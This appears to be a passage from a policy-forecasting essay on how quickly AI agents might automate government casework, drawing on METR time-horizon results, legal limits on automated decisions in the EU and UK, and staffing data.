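Here t is the time a human takes, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1 and h were 12 hours, a model would finish a three-hour task 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. A department that pays benefits would care mainly about the 99% horizon, which METR doesn't publish because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

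Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly measured horizons have grown. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few very long tasks. By March Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

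*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of it. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

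The measure transfers poorly to an office. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and 26 models, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes a task's length hardly affects how hard AI finds it. Every step of the benefit claim above is shorter than 30 minutes. If office tasks behave like software tasks, how long a step takes an official barely predicts whether a model can do it. The result also means that going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger advance than going from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

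### The case for fast change

The strongest evidence for fast change comes from AI companies' research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. These AI Futures Project forecasters now expect that sometime in 2027 an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, unless AI development is deliberately and substantially slowed.

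Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the same estimate to argue against economists who stress bottlenecks. AI research needs computing power as well as labour, so if a strong version of the weak-link view were right, extra labour alone would achieve little. But extra labour appears to have roughly doubled the pace of research. Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

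The argument works well for AI research but less well for a benefit office. A laboratory can change its procedures in a week, can discard a failed experiment, and needs nobody's consent. An office that wants to remove a check from its procedures may need a minister's approval or a new regulation.

The big trials in British government tested models from 2024, and exposure scores rise when newer models do the scoring. The trials also tested an assistant, which an official has to open, instruct and correct. An agent that works through the claims queue overnight doesn't depend on anybody remembering to use it, so it could be used for close to 100% of the work it covers. It can also carry out a series of steps, which an assistant in a word processor mostly can't.

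### The case for slow change

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on the use of AI for their own work. At 80% reliability, Naam's reconstruction of the trend gives the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam attributes the gap to the choice of test tasks, because people who build tests prefer work that a computer can mark.

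Naam also lists the replies: the general index of AI ability used to build the trend may be the wrong one, Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies that published data, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Impossible tasks could explain a lot of the gap, because even a few can keep a model from reaching an 80% success rate. But closing a gap of more than a hundredfold would take a great many of them.

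*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks by themselves. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. Finishing nearly half of the longer tasks is a lot, but the agents could still have a very short time horizon at 80% reliability if they do some kinds of work well and others badly. A benefit office could use such an agent safely only if it could tell beforehand which kinds of work the agent does well.

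Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. METR similarly warns that an eight-hour horizon on its own measure doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, because the test tasks come with clear instructions and most jobs involve other people.

Other obstacles have little to do with models. Ledingham and colleagues name legal and accountability requirements, data and infrastructure, procurement, and organisations' capacity for change. The science department estimated that 28% of central government's computer systems in 2024 were legacy technology, meaning old systems that are hard to maintain or connect to new ones. An agent may be unable to open or update records in these systems.

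Past reforms of the same function were slow too. The government first planned to move everyone onto Universal Credit by 2017, but in 2025 it was still transferring claimants from the old benefits. Laura Gilbert doubted the £45 billion estimate for a similar reason.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason to expect partial automation even without these obstacles. It cites a dataset of the views of 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts on 844 tasks. About 46% of the tasks fell into a "green light" group for automation, and a similar share fell into groups where automation is unwelcome or not yet feasible. This evidence suggests that many tasks go best when AI does part of the work and a person guides or refines it.

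Model capability seems to be less of an obstacle than law and management for routine, rule-based claims, but more of one for claims with messy evidence. The length of tasks that models can complete could keep growing at the rate METR has measured for another two years without changing how many officials have to read each file, since law and management decide that.

### What the law allows

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects, but a member state can authorise such decisions by law, with safeguards. An agency can't avoid this rule by adding an official who approves everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever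 receives the score draws strongly on it.

Legislatures may limit which decisions can be automated. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, allows a fully automated decision only where a law permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. Under this rule, a model could calculate a benefit from a declared income but could not decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

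Britain is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if the people affected are told, can challenge the decision and can obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which every disability benefit claim contains. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

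The right to human intervention also limits how much time automation saves. Suppose officials take an hour to decide or review a claim, and an agent decides 90 of every 100 claims alone. If 15% of those 90 claimants ask for a review, officials spend 10 + 13.5 = 23.5 hours on work that used to take 100. The agent makes 90% of the decisions but saves 76.5% of the time, and it would save less if its mistakes led more people to call.

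For now, policy restricts automation more than statute does. Government guidance rules out leaving critical decisions to AI agents alone, and the Home Office has its own rule about reading the evidence in asylum claims. Ministers could relax either rule without an Act of Parliament, so forecasters should watch guidance as closely as legislation. But ministers would be accountable for any resulting mistakes, which few would take lightly after Robodebt.

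### Which functions might go first

Putting the bottlenecks and the law together gives a rough order. This is a judgement, and it runs from the likeliest to the least likely:

| Function | What would hold it back |
|---|---|
| Updating an address or issuing a standard certificate | Proving who is asking |
| Answering questions about published rules | A minority of wrong or partial answers |
| Deciding a benefit claim based on income | Missing or conflicting evidence |
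| Deciding a disability benefit claim | Medical evidence, judgement and rules on health data |
| Deciding an asylum claim | Judging credibility, and harm that nobody can undo |

Ordinary software has already automated functions like those in the top row, such as the vehicle tax check, because the records are digital and applying the rule requires no judgment. Language models extend this automation to requests that arrive as letters or conversations, but they don't supply evidence that nobody has collected.

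### Targets that can serve as tests

Government targets are useful to a forecaster if they have a number and a date. In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said that departments would cut their administration budgets by 15% by the end of the decade and that about 10,000 Civil Service jobs could go. The official headcount rose 1.5%, from 549,660 that month to 557,825 by 2026. The target could still be met, because administration budgets exclude most frontline staff and the deadline is years away, but there is no sign of automation in staff numbers so far.

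Pye's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget promised a "digital overhaul" of government to reduce spending. The Institute for Government's *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* argues that the new chancellor's ambitious announcements need backing up. Other promises are too vague for any statistic to disprove. For example, the digital strategy of January 2026 promised to transform the operations of the state, according to Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026).

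The US federal civilian workforce shrank by nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3%, in 2025, according to a watchdog's figures reported in *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved* (Rowland, 2026). Just the News, in *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump*, puts the loss since January 2025 at about that number. During these cuts, in August 2025, the government's purchasing agency arranged for each federal agency to have ChatGPT for a year for $1.

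The departures came from resignation schemes and dismissals, not from software taking over the work. In *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, Newhouse (2026) reports that agencies replaced 20,600 of those who took the main resignation offer. The government's personnel office disputed the analysis and said it also showed that about 85% had not been replaced. Together the two figures imply about 137,000 departures under that offer.

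A forecast should depend on whether the work still got done after staff reductions, and in at least one case it did not. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found that staff reductions had cut back oversight of the security of nuclear material. In an August commentary, *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies*, Breeden (2026) describes government leaders as still testing ways to bring in practical uses of AI.

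Some governments have announced AI systems that do more than assist. In its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, Abu Dhabi promises to automate all government processes and create an "AI-native" government. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a virtual assistant called Diella the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025. In the same month, Ukraine added an AI agent to Diia, its public services platform. The agent's first service was providing income certificates.

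Ukraine's example is the most informative of these, because an agent that issues a certificate completes a whole transaction. It is also the easiest kind of transaction, since the agent only looks up one record and makes no judgment. Awarding contracts requires judging bids, so Albania's claim depends on how many tenders the software has decided without an official, which its ministerial title doesn't show.

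By late 2026, British departments had delivered tools that help officials and answer questions from the public. Asylum decision-makers have summaries, programmers have coding assistants, and GOV.UK Chat explains guidance. No department appears to have handed a whole function to a language model. The main test will be the planned agents for citizens, which could be available nationwide from late 2027.

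### What to track

A forecaster could follow these indicators, roughly in order of how directly they measure automation:

- The share of decisions that take effect without an official opening the file, for each function. Few governments publish this, and one that has automated a function should find it easy to.
- Cases decided per hour of officials' time, alongside the error rate from specialists' marking. If only the first improves, the office may be checking less.
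- The waiting time at each step of a function. If decisions speed up while the queue for medical reports grows, the bottleneck has moved.
- How often claimants ask for a person to look again, and how often that changes the result.
- The share of planted errors that officials catch, which shows whether a department can safely cut its checks.
- Models' success at 80% reliability or higher on real office work. Results at 50% say little about casework.
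- Changes to the law and to guidance on automated decisions, above all permission for refusals as well as approvals.
- Spending on administration against the 15% target, after adding back the cost of software, contractors and work moved to other bodies.
- For each announced agent, the number of transactions it completed last month, and how many an official had to finish.
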